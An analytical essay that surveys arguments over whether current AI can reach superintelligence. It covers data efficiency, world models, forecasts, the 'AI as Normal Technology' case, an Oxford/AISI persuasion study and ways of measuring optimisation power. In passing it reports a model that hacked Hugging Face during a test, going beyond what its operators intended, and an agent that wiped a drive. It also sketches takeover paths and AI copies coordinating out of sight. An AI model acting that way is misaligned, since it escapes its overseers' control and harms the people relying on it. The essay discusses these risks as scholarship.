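Chollet defines intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills. On this definition, a high score means little unless we know how much practice went into it. *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) revisits a podcast interview in which he called language models a dead end for AGI. He also said that OpenAI had set back progress by five to ten years, because money had gone into language models at the expense of other approaches.

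People need far less text than large models do. A typical large model trains on about 20 trillion tokens, or word-sized pieces of text. Someone who hears or reads 20,000 words a day will have encountered about 150 million by the age of twenty, less than a hundred-thousandth as many. This is partly because gradient descent changes a model's weights only slightly with each example, so the model may need many repetitions to learn a rare pattern. A person can often fit a single new example into an existing understanding of how things work. Evolution also gives people a head start, and, as Sutton stresses, children choose what to look at next.

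However, a calculation by LeCun complicates the claim that people need little data. The Chinese technology site IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026) reported it in November. LeCun puts nearly all the publicly available text on the internet at 20 to 30 trillion tokens, or roughly 100 terabytes. A child is awake for about 16,000 hours in its first four years, and its optic nerves carry about two megabytes a second:

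16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 megabytes ≈ 115 terabytes

LeCun estimates that a four-year-old has taken in about as much data through vision alone as the largest language models do from text, and he concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI. If his estimate is right, though, people need a lot of data to learn too. A teenager may need only a few hours of driving practice because they have already spent years watching things move.

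The calculation counts raw data, and what a child sees changes little from one second to the next. People blind from birth are no less intelligent, so the volume of visual data can't be what matters most. Developers now also train on images, audio and video, so "text alone" no longer describes what they do.

The size of the gap also depends on which stage of a language model is compared with a person. Initial training has to supply what a person gets from both evolution and childhood, so it would be fairer to compare an adult with the finished model. The finished model can often learn an unfamiliar format, or the rules of a made-up game, from two or three examples in its context, so the gap is then much narrower. But it does not retain what it learned after the session ends, unless software saves a note of it.

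### Predicting what an action will do

LeCun left Meta in November 2025 and founded AMI, which has raised $1.03 billion to build "world models", according to The News' *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*. In the interview that 鉅亨網 covered, he said that language models cannot predict the consequences of actions and do not plan by search, and that no patch will fix either flaw. Before crossing a road, a person imagines stepping out now or waiting a few seconds, but LeCun thinks a language model only reproduces the way people write about such situations. When a model reasons in writing, he argues, it picks the passage that sounds most like a good plan, without comparing the outcomes of different plans.

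His example is a user who asks whether to walk to a car wash 100 metres away. Many models recommend walking because it is so close, and overlook that the car has to get there too.

A world model predicts the next state of the world from the present state and an action. A planner can then try out sequences of actions inside the model, compare the results with its goal and carry out the best sequence. Deep Blue planned in much the same way, but its programmers could give it the rules of chess, whereas a world model has to learn how the world behaves. LeCun's design predicts an abstract description of the next state that leaves out most of the detail. Similarly, if you push an open bottle of water, you know it may fall over, but you don't know which way it will fall.

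The best early evidence for this design, according to 鉅亨網, is LeWorldModel, published in March 2026. With only 15 million parameters, it succeeded in 96% of attempts at control tasks such as Push-T, which involves pushing a block into position, and planned up to nearly 50 times faster than existing methods. These are good results for such a small model, but pushing a block is much simpler than running a household, and we don't yet know how well the approach scales.

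LeCun would reserve language models for language, code and mathematics. He said in Seoul in October that they do well at tasks with predictable sequences, but that most information about the real world is much harder to predict (IT之家, *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界*, 2026). He pointed out that nobody has built a level-5 car, one that can drive itself anywhere in any conditions.

The weak point in LeCun's argument is the claim that a text predictor has no internal model of the world. Some knowledge of how bottles fall would help it predict the next line of a story about a falling bottle, so training on text could produce such a model. An agent can also make up for poor foresight by acting and observing the result. A coding agent, for example, can run a program instead of predicting what it will do. This works where mistakes are easy to undo, but they aren't always, even in software. LeCun mentions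 a coding agent that wiped a hard drive by mistake.

Genewein and colleagues raise a related worry, the "abstraction barrier". Today's models learn mainly from concepts that people have already formed and written down, so they may be unable to form new ones from raw data, as scientists do. The mathematical results of autumn 2026 don't settle this, because a proof can be new without introducing a new concept. Even if individual systems hit the barrier near the human level, large groups of them might get well past it. But Genewein and colleagues think removing the barrier directly may require a paradigm shift towards learning by interaction.

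### Reliability

In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus object to treating test results as evidence of general intelligence. They argue that even correct solutions to open mathematical problems are not enough, because AGI originally meant flexible competence that holds up in unfamiliar situations. Marcus told the South Korean newspaper 아시아경제, in *마커스 "AGI 가능하지만 현 AI는 패턴 인식기일 뿐"*, that AGI is possible but will need ideas that nobody has had yet, as well as a closer combination of neural networks with older AI methods based on explicit symbols and rules.

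Small differences in reliability matter greatly in long tasks. If a task has 100 steps and an agent gets each one right 99% of the time, it will complete the whole task without error only 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). At 99.9% per step, the figure rises to 90%. This helps explain why impressive systems can disappoint in ordinary work, and why modest improvements can make long tasks feasible. Agents that notice and correct their own mistakes do better than these figures.

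In *The great Generative AI unraveling*, a November essay mostly about finance, Marcus (2026) wrote that the systems are still poor at following instructions. He allowed that they may be improving, but doubted that they would improve fast enough to justify the trillions of dollars companies are investing. This is weaker than claiming that present methods cannot produce superhuman systems. Developers have also adopted something like his remedy of combining neural networks with symbolic systems, for example by having language models write proofs for Lean to check.

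Each of the alleged gaps suggests a test:

| Alleged gap | Result that would show it had closed |
|---|---|
| Learning on the job | Over six months in one job, an agent improves as much as a good new employee and keeps its earlier skills |
| Learning without a checker | Reward training on code and mathematics brings similar gains in work with slow or disputed results, such as running a business |
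| Learning from few examples | An agent masters unfamiliar tasks with no more practice than a person needs, and its developers have not trained it on similar ones |
| Predicting consequences | A robot does the chores in a home it has never seen, or a car learns to drive anywhere after tens of hours of practice |
| Reliability | In everyday work, including unusual cases, failure rates fall to those of a competent professional |

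### How the sceptics' predictions have fared

Systems based on deep learning have overcome some of the limits that sceptics predicted. Marcus wrote in The New Yorker in 2012 that deep learning had no obvious way of performing logical inferences and would probably have trouble with abstract ideas. In early 2026, he quoted the passage again in *LLM “reasoning” continues to be deeply flawed* and cited a new review by Caltech and Stanford researchers of reasoning failures. By the end of November, Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge had produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that a computer can check. Models still make reasoning errors, so the warning about reliability stands, but the claim that systems based on deep learning cannot carry out long chains of logic is no longer credible.

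Karpathy said in October 2025 that agents "just don't work" and that it would take about a decade to deal with all their shortcomings. He considered this timeline five to ten times more pessimistic than many public predictions (Fortune, 2025). In May 2026 he joined the team at Anthropic that runs the initial training of Claude, according to Axios' *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic* (2026). By October he was saying that the most advanced AI could finish in weeks what would once have taken experienced professionals years, though most professionals still saw "only a modest uplift", according to Business Today's *Only 5,000 people have access to AI agents*. For software, a decade now looks far too long, but the lack of continual learning, one of the shortcomings he named in 2025, is still a problem.

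Models have also improved quickly on Chollet's tests. The ARC Prize Foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) reports that the model scored 62.7% on a test where the best models had scored less than 1% in March.

According to 鉅亨網, LeCun said that by early 2027 the need for a new paradigm would be obvious to everyone, though there might not be a solution by then. Genewein and colleagues lend him some support, describing a "relatively broad consensus" that today's approach is insufficient for AGI. But they expect extensions of current methods to supply at least some of what is missing, and in November several prominent forecasts moved towards earlier dates. It doesn't look as if everyone will agree with him by early 2027. His examples of driving and household robots have held up better.

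It is hard to judge whether the sceptics were right, because the systems have changed. Those who said that predicting text would not be enough can fairly claim that developers proved them right by adding reinforcement learning, tools and external memory. Sutton told 金 that the arrival of agents is bringing the field back to learning from experience, after eight years in which he thinks it relied too much on human data. But the extended systems still have the same kind of network at their core, so none of this makes language models a dead end.

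### The long forecasts

Two large forecasting efforts gave later dates than the forecasts of November 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel of experts and superforecasters in April and May. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) uses a demanding definition of AGI, a system that is better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median panellist gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If it does arrive by then, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Without that condition, the experts' figures imply only about a 40% chance by 2050 (half of 80%). Even this system might fall well short of DeepMind's threshold for superintelligence, which requires outperforming large groups of experts.

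As of late July 2026, the forecasting site Metaculus forecast "weakly general AI" for August 2028 and the "first general AI system" for October 2032. To count as weakly general, a single system must pass several tests, including learning the video game Montezuma's Revenge from less than 100 hours of play. The general system must also assemble a complicated model car, given suitable robotic hardware. Much of the 18-year difference between the 2032 date and the experts' 2050 may therefore come from the definitions, and some from who made the forecasts.

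All these figures predate METR's report on Anthropic and the autumn's mathematical results. The Forecasting Research Institute had already warned that benchmark results suggested its median expert was substantially underestimating progress (*What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...*, 2026). In July, Sutton cited 2040 as the field's median forecast for general intelligence, but said it could come ten years earlier or twenty years later.

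Dwarkesh Patel accepts the missing-ingredient argument but still expects superintelligence soon. Earlier in 2026 he would have said it was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now expects AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly in 2027. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) still maintains that the lack of basic learning abilities makes the models less productive, and that it is "totally wrong" to think a system like GPT-6 could automate all white-collar work. He changed his forecast because he expects AI to automate AI research within a couple of years and to compress a great deal of progress into the following year. Alex Turner, a former DeepMind researcher, likewise told NDTV in October that superintelligence could be 12 to 18 months away,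 even though AI still falls short in some aspects of common sense.

On this view the gaps are real, but automated researchers will close them. Their speed would depend partly on how easy the gaps are to measure. An automated researcher can test a faster training method in hours or days, but it may need six months to find out whether an agent keeps improving over six months in a job, unless a shorter test predicts the result.

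## The case that greater intelligence would not bring the feared power

Some critics accept that AI may outdo people at most intellectual work but deny that it would then control the world. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave the best-known version of this argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025. They expect AI's capabilities to keep increasing indefinitely but dispute how easily capability turns into power.

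### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor use "power" to mean the ability to modify one's environment. People today have much the same bodies and brains as their distant ancestors, but they can alter the planet's climate because they have better knowledge and tools. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore think it is a mistake to rank animals, people and machines on one scale of intelligence and use it to predict which would dominate. An AI system that designed a superb bridge would still need money, land, permits and labour to get it built, and people control all of these.

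Narayanan and Kapoor break the feared loss of control into two steps. AI systems first become capable enough to gain great power, and then they use it against human interests. People who fear superintelligence mostly doubt that anyone can prevent the first step, so they work on alignment, the effort to give AI systems goals that people would endorse. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer to stop capable systems from gaining that power. Operators can give a system only the access its task requires, monitor what it does, make its actions reversible and install automatic cut-offs.

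But these controls have to withstand the system's own abilities. The OpenAI model that hacked Hugging Face during a test went further than its operators intended. Operators also have a commercial reason to loosen the controls, because an agent that can spend money and change files is more useful than one that can't. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the market to correct this, since poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be good business. That is plausible for mistakes that customers notice, but the market offers less protection against a system that performs well while its operators keep widening its permissions.

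Narayanan and Kapoor also object to comparing AI with people who have no AI. DeepMind's threshold for superintelligence compares AI with human experts limited to the technology of 2010, but Narayanan and Kapoor see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people working with its help. Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, makes a similar point in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), on existential risk ("x-risk") from AI. She writes that an AI agent making art would have been far faster than an artist in 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than an artist in late 2022, who had image generators.

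Chess is an exception, because a human partner can do little better than accept the engine's moves. Narayanan and Kapoor think few real tasks reward rapid calculation so heavily. For those that do, such as controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers can automate the fast part and leave people in charge of the rest. But the more of the work AI does, the less it means to say that a person with AI can keep up with AI. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that a person who must approve every decision tends to approve them without real scrutiny or lose out to a less careful competitor, so they prefer audits and monitoring.

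They also expect AI's effects to arrive slowly. For nearly forty years after Edison opened his first central power station, electricity barely raised measured productivity, because factories gained little until their owners rearranged them around production lines. Organisations adopting AI likewise have to change their habits, staffing and rules. This argument doesn't cover deliberate attacks. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledged this in May 2026 in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, writing that an attacker can do harm without waiting for any organisation to adopt the technology, so the danger depends on whether a new ability helps attackers more than defenders. The same would be true of an AI system that sought power by breaking into computers.

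### Tasks with little room for improvement

Narayanan and Kapoor's other main claim is that many important tasks have a high irreducible error, meaning mistakes that nobody could avoid because the outcome depends partly on chance. Suppose that an event has a 70% chance of happening and that no obtainable information would settle it. A standard way to score a forecast is to count the outcome as 1 or 0 and square its distance from the stated probability, so that a lower score is better. If the true chance is p and the forecaster states q, the average score is:

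p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

Part of a forecaster's error is irreducible. If an event has a 70% chance of happening, an ideal forecaster who says 70% will have an average squared error of 0.21, and an ordinary one who says 60% will average 0.22. Greater intelligence can remove the difference of 0.01, but not the other 0.21.

Narayanan and Kapoor believe that people are already close to the limit of what is possible in forecasting and persuasion. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams of them, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their self-interest.

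Chaos can limit prediction even where nothing is left to chance. In a chaotic system, small errors in measuring the present grow exponentially. Grace gives the weather as a case where AI probably couldn't see much further ahead than people do. Assume, for illustration, that errors double every two days. If the initial error is e and the forecast becomes useless once the error reaches E, the forecast lasts for:

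2 × log₂(E/e) days

Measurements a thousand times better make e a thousand times smaller, which adds only 2 × log₂(1000) days, or about 20. Another thousandfold improvement would add about 20 more. A cleverer forecaster with the same instruments would gain even less, because thought cannot supply the missing information about the present state of the air.

A small edge in prediction can still be worth a lot. Grace notes that competitive tasks leave plenty of room to beat people, since you only have to be better than your opponent. The forecaster who says 70% scored only slightly better than the one who says 60%, but suppose the two bet against each other. The better forecaster pays 60 pence for a ticket that returns £1 if the event happens, and stakes a quarter of their money each time. After 100 bets, 70 of them won, they will have almost nine times as much money as they started with.

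Gaining an advantage over people also doesn't always require long forecasts. Someone who steals an administrator's password can use it without predicting the next election. Many plans also work through frequent correction, as when a pilot lands in gusty wind without predicting the gusts. An AI system that could persuade people, find flaws in software and react in milliseconds might gain a great deal of power even if it predicted the weather no better than anyone else. The more careful arguments about dangerous AI don't require a machine that could plan the next decade in detail, which the limits on forecasting rule out.

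Heylighen (2026) argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that AI may also be running out of ready-made knowledge. He thinks language models improved so quickly because they absorbed what billions of people had learned over thousands of years of observing, testing and refining. The models have now taken in most of it, so he expects more training on the same material to bring smaller gains. Further knowledge has to come from interacting with the world, through instruments, experiments and people in the right places, and he thinks no AI system could do that alone. He accepts that computing power greatly improves performance at proofs, code and chess, but he expects extra reasoning about societies, markets and ecosystems to bring diminishing returns, because reliable information is scarce. For example, crime statistics may show where burglaries are likely, but nobody has the data to predict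 who will commit one tonight.

Heylighen is probably right that new science needs new observations, but an AI system working for a pharmaceutical company could get them from the company's laboratories. Even without new science, existing knowledge may be enough to gain power over people. Heylighen lists code among the things that improve with computing power, and banks, hospitals and power grids all run on code.

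He also argues that no machine could work out how to remove every obstacle to its goal, because the possibilities multiply too fast. He calculates that even in chess, a machine would have to consider about 4 × 10⁸⁸ sequences to cover every line of play. Deep Blue examined a minute fraction of them and still beat Kasparov. An AI system could likewise outmanoeuvre people with a plan that is better than theirs, even if it isn't the best possible one.

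### A direct test of persuasion

The best evidence on persuasion comes from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies advanced AI. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, run between October 2025 and May 2026, in which 6,923 people held 18,978 text conversations.

In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a position on UK policy from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and then rated it again. A computer randomly assigned each of them a human or an AI persuader, without telling them which. For comparison, others chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The table shows how much each group of human persuaders shifted agreement relative to that chat, and how much further the AI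 systems shifted it.

| Human persuaders | Their effect, in percentage points | AI's lead over them, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters chose the topics, spent an average of eight paid hours preparing and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the second experiment, 43 of them returned for two four-hour coaching sessions, in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. The AI still beat them by 4.1 points, and their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

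When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to the coached debaters' pace and message length, it no longer outperformed them. Without those limits, its messages averaged 294 words and arrived in less than a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. The limits also reduced the number of checkable factual claims the AI made from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across all the groups, human and AI, more claims were associated with more persuasion, and false claims worked about as well as true ones. Because speed, length and the number of claims all changed together, the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed.

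The fourth experiment measured behaviour by giving participants a £1 bonus and letting them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Canvassers whose firm had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average donation by 6.6 pence compared with the neutral chat. Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence.

Most of these effects faded. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed the participants again, most of them about ten months after the political conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, indistinguishable from zero. Neither had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating. Repeated conversations might sustain or strengthen the effect, but the researchers didn't test that.

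The setting also favoured the AI in some ways. Participants were paid volunteers exchanging written messages with strangers, so the results may not carry over to a phone call or to a friend's advice. Human persuaders could not paste in prepared text, or type while they waited for an answer. Outside a paid study, few people will spend 14 minutes arguing about policy with a stranger.

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that events have falsified or soon will falsify their predictions about forecasting and persuasion. The claim about persuasion goes too far. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not surpass trained people at getting others to act against their own self-interest, and changing one's mind about a policy requires no such sacrifice. They had already discussed an earlier test in which people gave up a £20 bonus to charity, and objected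 that people often donate voluntarily, so giving away part of £1 is even weaker evidence.

The results count against the broader idea that people are already near the limit of persuasion, at least in writing. They also show that speed matters in a task unlike chess. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that the debaters should have had AI too. A debater who passed on an AI's messages would presumably have done about as well as the AI. But then the AI would have done the persuading, and the debater would have chosen only what the AI argued for.

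Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that, for mass persuasion, how many people hear a message may matter more than how persuasive it is. The canvassers in the third experiment had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers. With enough chips, an AI system could hold 10,000 at once, though getting people to take part would be harder.

### Whether intelligence or society made people powerful

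A common argument for fearing superintelligence is that people dominate other animals because they are more intelligent, so something more intelligent than people would dominate them in turn. Grace doubts the premise. She imagines Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, and Bob, an average American today. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across an ocean. Bob's advantage comes from knowledge that generations of people have accumulated and shared, and from a society where millions of people coordinate through banks, markets and the internet. An AI system that was only as clever as one person, and had nothing else to rely on, would be in Alice's position.

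Grace applies the same reasoning to new technology. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the mathematician John von Neumann working on it, so she argues that we should not expect a system somewhat cleverer than him to invent new weapons by itself. She also finds that intelligence explains only a little of who holds power in present-day society. People with an IQ of 130 earn roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than average, and Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, "isn't a major force in the world".

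The comparison with a whole society has exceptions. Grace points out that in some kinds of mathematics, the hardest problem humanity can solve is the hardest its best mathematician can solve, so a machine that surpasses the best individual surpasses everyone. This does not apply to building a weapon or running a country, because the work is too large for any one person.

The economist Robin Hanson has argued since at least 2008, when he debated Yudkowsky on a blog, that growth comes mostly from many small innovations by people and firms that trade with and copy one another. He concludes that a single project is unlikely to improve itself fast enough to overtake everyone else. One of his examples is Douglas Engelbart, who in the 1960s set out to build computer tools that would make his team better at building tools. The team invented the mouse, but its ideas spread to other organisations and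 its lead did not compound.

Hanson has suggested that a machine economy might double within months or even weeks, compared with about 15 years for the industrial economy. He expects many competing owners to share in that growth, so his argument is strongest against the scenario in which one machine escapes from a laboratory and outgrows the rest of the world. It is weaker if a company keeps its best systems to itself and uses them for its own research, because its rivals then have less to copy. It also leaves open whether people would keep much influence in an economy where machines did nearly all the work.

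Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence soon but agrees that power is mostly social. Patel (2026) remarks in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* that if intelligence meant the ability to achieve one's goals, Stalin would have been the most intelligent person who ever lived. Leaders are powerful because many people accept their authority and cooperate with them. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died poor, but a country with many inventors like him built an empire. Patel expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else "in normal capitalist ways", rather than a single AI to outthink them.

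However, if people became powerful by organising, copied AI systems could organise too. One reader replied to Patel that thousands of nearly identical copies might pursue shared goals in ways that people would find hard to prevent or even detect. Grace guesses that AI systems would be better than people at absorbing humanity's knowledge and at coordinating, which might put them in an even stronger position than the argument from individual intelligence suggests.

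A hundred thousand copies of an AI, each working at ten times human speed, would need less than four months to put in as much labour as the Manhattan Project's workforce did in three years. But most of the project's workers built and ran plants, which copies without bodies could not have done without robots or people's cooperation.

Corporations are already organisations of this kind. They pursue goals that differ from the public's and do things no individual could, but, as Grace observes, few people expect them to destroy humanity. One reason may be that the people in them can refuse an order, resign or go to the police. Copies of one AI system might all refuse a harmful order or all carry it out, so the safety of an organisation made up of them would depend much more on how that one system behaves.

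AI systems also start without much of what gives people a place in society, such as legal rights and wages, and their owners keep the proceeds of their work. On a Carnegie Endowment podcast, Kapoor argued that even capable systems could not wield power in the real world unless people and institutions made choices that allowed it. People might make those choices willingly, though. A firm that lets AI set its prices and choose its suppliers may do better than a rival that waits for a manager's approval, and the rival then has to do the same or shrink. If Patel is right about automated firms, people could lose a great deal of control in this way without any machine deceiving them.

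### Observations that would favour each side

The forecasting prediction is the easiest to check. The claim of irreducible error would gain support if trained teams with simple tools still matched the best AI systems over several years of geopolitical questions, and a consistent and substantial lead for AI would refute it. Informative experiments on persuasion would involve higher stakes and repeated contact. Narayanan and Kapoor's case would look stronger if the AI's advantage disappeared when people had their savings or vote at stake, and weaker if AI systems proved much better than skilled human fraudsters at getting people to hand over money or passwords.

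Business will also provide evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor predict, roughly, that AI will do most of the work in many firms while people still decide what to buy, whom to hire and which contracts to sign, and that this will not put the firms at a disadvantage. If firms that AI runs almost entirely take market share from those with human managers, that would support Patel's expectation. Grace describes another possibility, that science speeds up only where thinking was the bottleneck and people soon learn to resist cleverer advertising. If groups of AI copies completed projects that now take a large organisation, with people supplying little more than the budget, that would be evidence against her doubts.

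No AI system has taken control of anything important so far, but this doesn't favour either side, because both expect this lack of takeovers from systems that are still fairly weak and have limited access. It would be more informative if an AI system obtained money, computing power or authority that its operators had not granted and could not take back.

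## Whether the power of an optimiser can be measured

People who argue about superintelligence often claim that one system is a more powerful optimiser than another, than the best living chemist, or than everyone put together. They need a scale to say how much more powerful it is. Yudkowsky proposed the best-known one in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008).

### Counting in bits

The calculation needs a ranking of all possible outcomes by the optimiser's own preferences, and a probability for each outcome if no optimiser were at work. If p is the total probability of the outcomes at least as good as the one achieved, then:

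optimisation power = −log₂ p bits

Suppose a safe has 10,000 equally likely combinations and only one opens it. Opening it on the first try is a one-in-10,000 result, which scores 13.3 bits. A one-in-a-million result scores 19.9 bits, because 2 to the power of 19.9 is about a million. Each extra bit halves the size of the target. This logarithmic scale keeps the numbers manageable when targets are tiny. Yudkowsky points out, for example, that it would take far more than a trillion random reorderings of a book's letters to produce a play as good as Shakespeare's.

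The score is also evidence that an optimiser exists, because luck alone would produce a 20-bit result only about once in a million tries. But this works only if the ranking isn't made up afterwards. After 30 coin tosses, anyone can claim that some mind wanted exactly that sequence and exerted 30 bits of optimisation to get it. Yudkowsky's answer is to subtract the number of bits needed to describe the goal. Describing the desired sequence takes 30 bits, which cancels the 30 bits it explains. This quantifies the requirement in his reply to Hanson that calling something an optimiser must help with prediction. A goal has to predict more bits than it takes to describe, and no simpler description may do as well.

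### The best of a thousand answers

The whole calculation is possible for best-of-n sampling from a language model. The model writes n answers to the same question, an automatic scorer ranks them, and the developer keeps the top one. The baseline is what the model writes without this selection.

If no two answers tie, n random answers from the model divide the ranking of its possible answers into n + 1 gaps that are equal on average. The expected share of possible answers that beat the best of the n is therefore 1/(n + 1). For n = 1,000, the best answer is expected to be in about the top thousandth, which corresponds to about 10 bits.

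Researchers usually measure something else, the KL divergence, which OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* describes as a measure of how much optimisation someone has done. It compares the probability of each answer with selection to its probability without selection, takes the logarithm of the ratio, and averages over the answers that selection produces. Let u be an answer's position in the ranking, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. The best of n answers falls below u only if all n do, which has probability uⁿ. Selection therefore multiplies the probability of an answer at position u by nuⁿ⁻¹. At the very top the factor is n, and halfway down it is almost zero. The average of ln u for the chosen answer is −1/n, so the average logarithm of the factor is:

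ln n + (n − 1) × (−1/n) = ln n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 1,000, this gives a shift of 6.9 − 1.0 = 5.9 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. One nat is 1.44 bits, so this equals 8.5 bits.

The shift is smaller than 10 bits because there is a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) that none of the 1,000 answers is in the top thousandth. If the developer kept drawing until an answer landed there, the shift would be −log₂(1/1000), or about 10 bits, and the two measures would agree. Best-of-n spreads its choices more widely, which keeps them closer to the model's ordinary answers. For large n, the gap between the measures approaches one nat, or about 1.44 bits. The 8.5 bits measure how much selection changed the model's behaviour, rather than where the chosen answer typically ranks, which is what the 10 bits describe.

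| Answers to choose from | Bits, from expected rank | Bits, from shift in distribution | Chance of beating one ordinary answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.5 | 2.0 | 90.9% |
| 100 | 6.7 | 5.2 | 99.0% |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 8.5 | 99.9% |
| 10,000 | 13.3 | 11.8 | 99.99% |

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula for the shift, which many papers had treated as exact, is only an upper limit. Their simplest counterexample is a model that answers yes or no with equal probability, where yes is the better answer. However many answers the developer draws, selection can at most raise the chance of yes from 50% to 100%, which is a shift of one bit. For a thousand draws, the formula gives 8.5 bits. The formula is nearly exact only if repeated answers are very unlikely. With a thousand draws, each possible answer would need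 a probability well below one in a million, which is realistic for an essay but not for a multiple-choice question.

All these figures measure success by the scorer's ranking, which is only a stand-in for quality. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied how optimising too hard for such a stand-in can make the real results worse.

The score also depends heavily on the baseline. When each model's answers are measured against its own ordinary output, a weak model's best answer out of a thousand scores 10 bits, while a much stronger model's only answer gets no credit for selection, even if it is far better.

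### What a count of bits leaves out

The same problem arises wherever people can choose which outcomes to count. Suppose a pupil who is asked for the capital of France writes "Paris". The answer measures 23.5 bits if the possible outcomes are all of the roughly 12 million five-letter strings, 7.6 bits if they are the world's roughly 200 capitals, and 2 bits if they are the four options on a multiple-choice paper. Yudkowsky's rule is to use the probabilities that would hold without an optimiser. The rule is clear enough for a shuffled deck of cards, but nobody can say what a national economy would look like if no one in it were trying to achieve anything.

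People also tend to use their own abilities as the baseline. They give little credit to a solution that seems obvious to them, even if a chimpanzee would almost never find it. Yudkowsky thinks this is one reason people say there has been no progress in AI.

Another objection is that bits measure how rare an outcome is, but not how much it is worth. Yudkowsky himself imagines a switch that will either save or destroy the world, when nobody knows which way it is set. Forcing it to the safe setting takes one bit, the same as forcing a coin to land heads. Stuart Armstrong, who also writes about AI risk, argued in *How to measure optimisation power* (2012) that many bits can bring little gain. He wrote that an AI is not one to fear if its solution is ten thousand bits harder to find than the human one but only slightly better.

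Some readers replied that this is a fact about the problem rather than a fault in the measure. If half of all solutions achieve at least 99% of the highest possible value, one bit is enough to reach 99%, and a hundred more bits can add only the last 1%. They are right, but Armstrong's point still holds for anyone trying to assess danger, because a bit count doesn't show whether a problem is of this kind. Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about superhuman forecasting concern such a problem, where improving on a competent answer adds little value.

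Bits don't measure difficulty either. One reply to Armstrong compares two tasks. The first is subtraction, or finding the number that must be added to one given number to make another. The second is finding the true and false values that make a long logical formula true. If each task has 300 binary digits to fill in and one correct solution, both score 300 bits. A pocket computer does the subtraction instantly, but nobody knows a method that quickly solves every formula of that kind.

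Exhaustive search seems to make measuring an optimiser's power harder, since trying every possibility always finds the best one eventually. The reply in the same discussion was that an AI has limited time, so if someone is going to switch it off in a year and it has found nothing by then, it scores nothing. This reply works if the score applies to a complete system, including its hardware, electricity and deadline, rather than to an algorithm in the abstract.

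But a complete system also includes its money and tools. Someone who has been given the combination to the safe scores 13.3 bits, as much as a brilliant safe-cracker. In the comments on Yudkowsky's essay, one reader objected that wealth and power also let people achieve unlikely goals. Another replied that wealth is a way of outsourcing intelligence, as when someone buys a phone instead of designing one. Whether tools should count depends on the purpose of the measurement. Counting them makes it harder to compare intelligence, which is the confusion Patel complained of when he used Stalin as his example. But a comparison of danger has to include them, since an AI system with a bank account can do more harm than the same system without one.

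A very narrow system can also get a very high score. A chess player has about 35 legal moves in a typical position. An engine that always found the single best one would score about 5 bits a move, or roughly 200 bits over a game of 40 moves, even if it could do nothing but play chess. It would score another 200 bits in the next game without being any more capable. Dovetail, a group that studies the theory of agents, avoids this accumulation by defining "optimisation power" as the amount of optimisation per unit of time, just as power in physics is energy per unit of time. An engine then can't raise its score by playing more games, but it can still score highly while being just as narrow.

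### Efficiency across domains

Yudkowsky's essay ends by defining intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", not as bits of optimisation in a single field. Under this definition, the chess engine rates poorly because it works in only one domain, and exhaustive search because it wastes resources.

The definition does not specify which domains count or how much weight each one gets. If half the weight goes to board games, a game-playing program may outrank a competent doctor. The Legg–Hutter score solves this problem with a fixed weighting of all computable environments, but nobody can compute the score.

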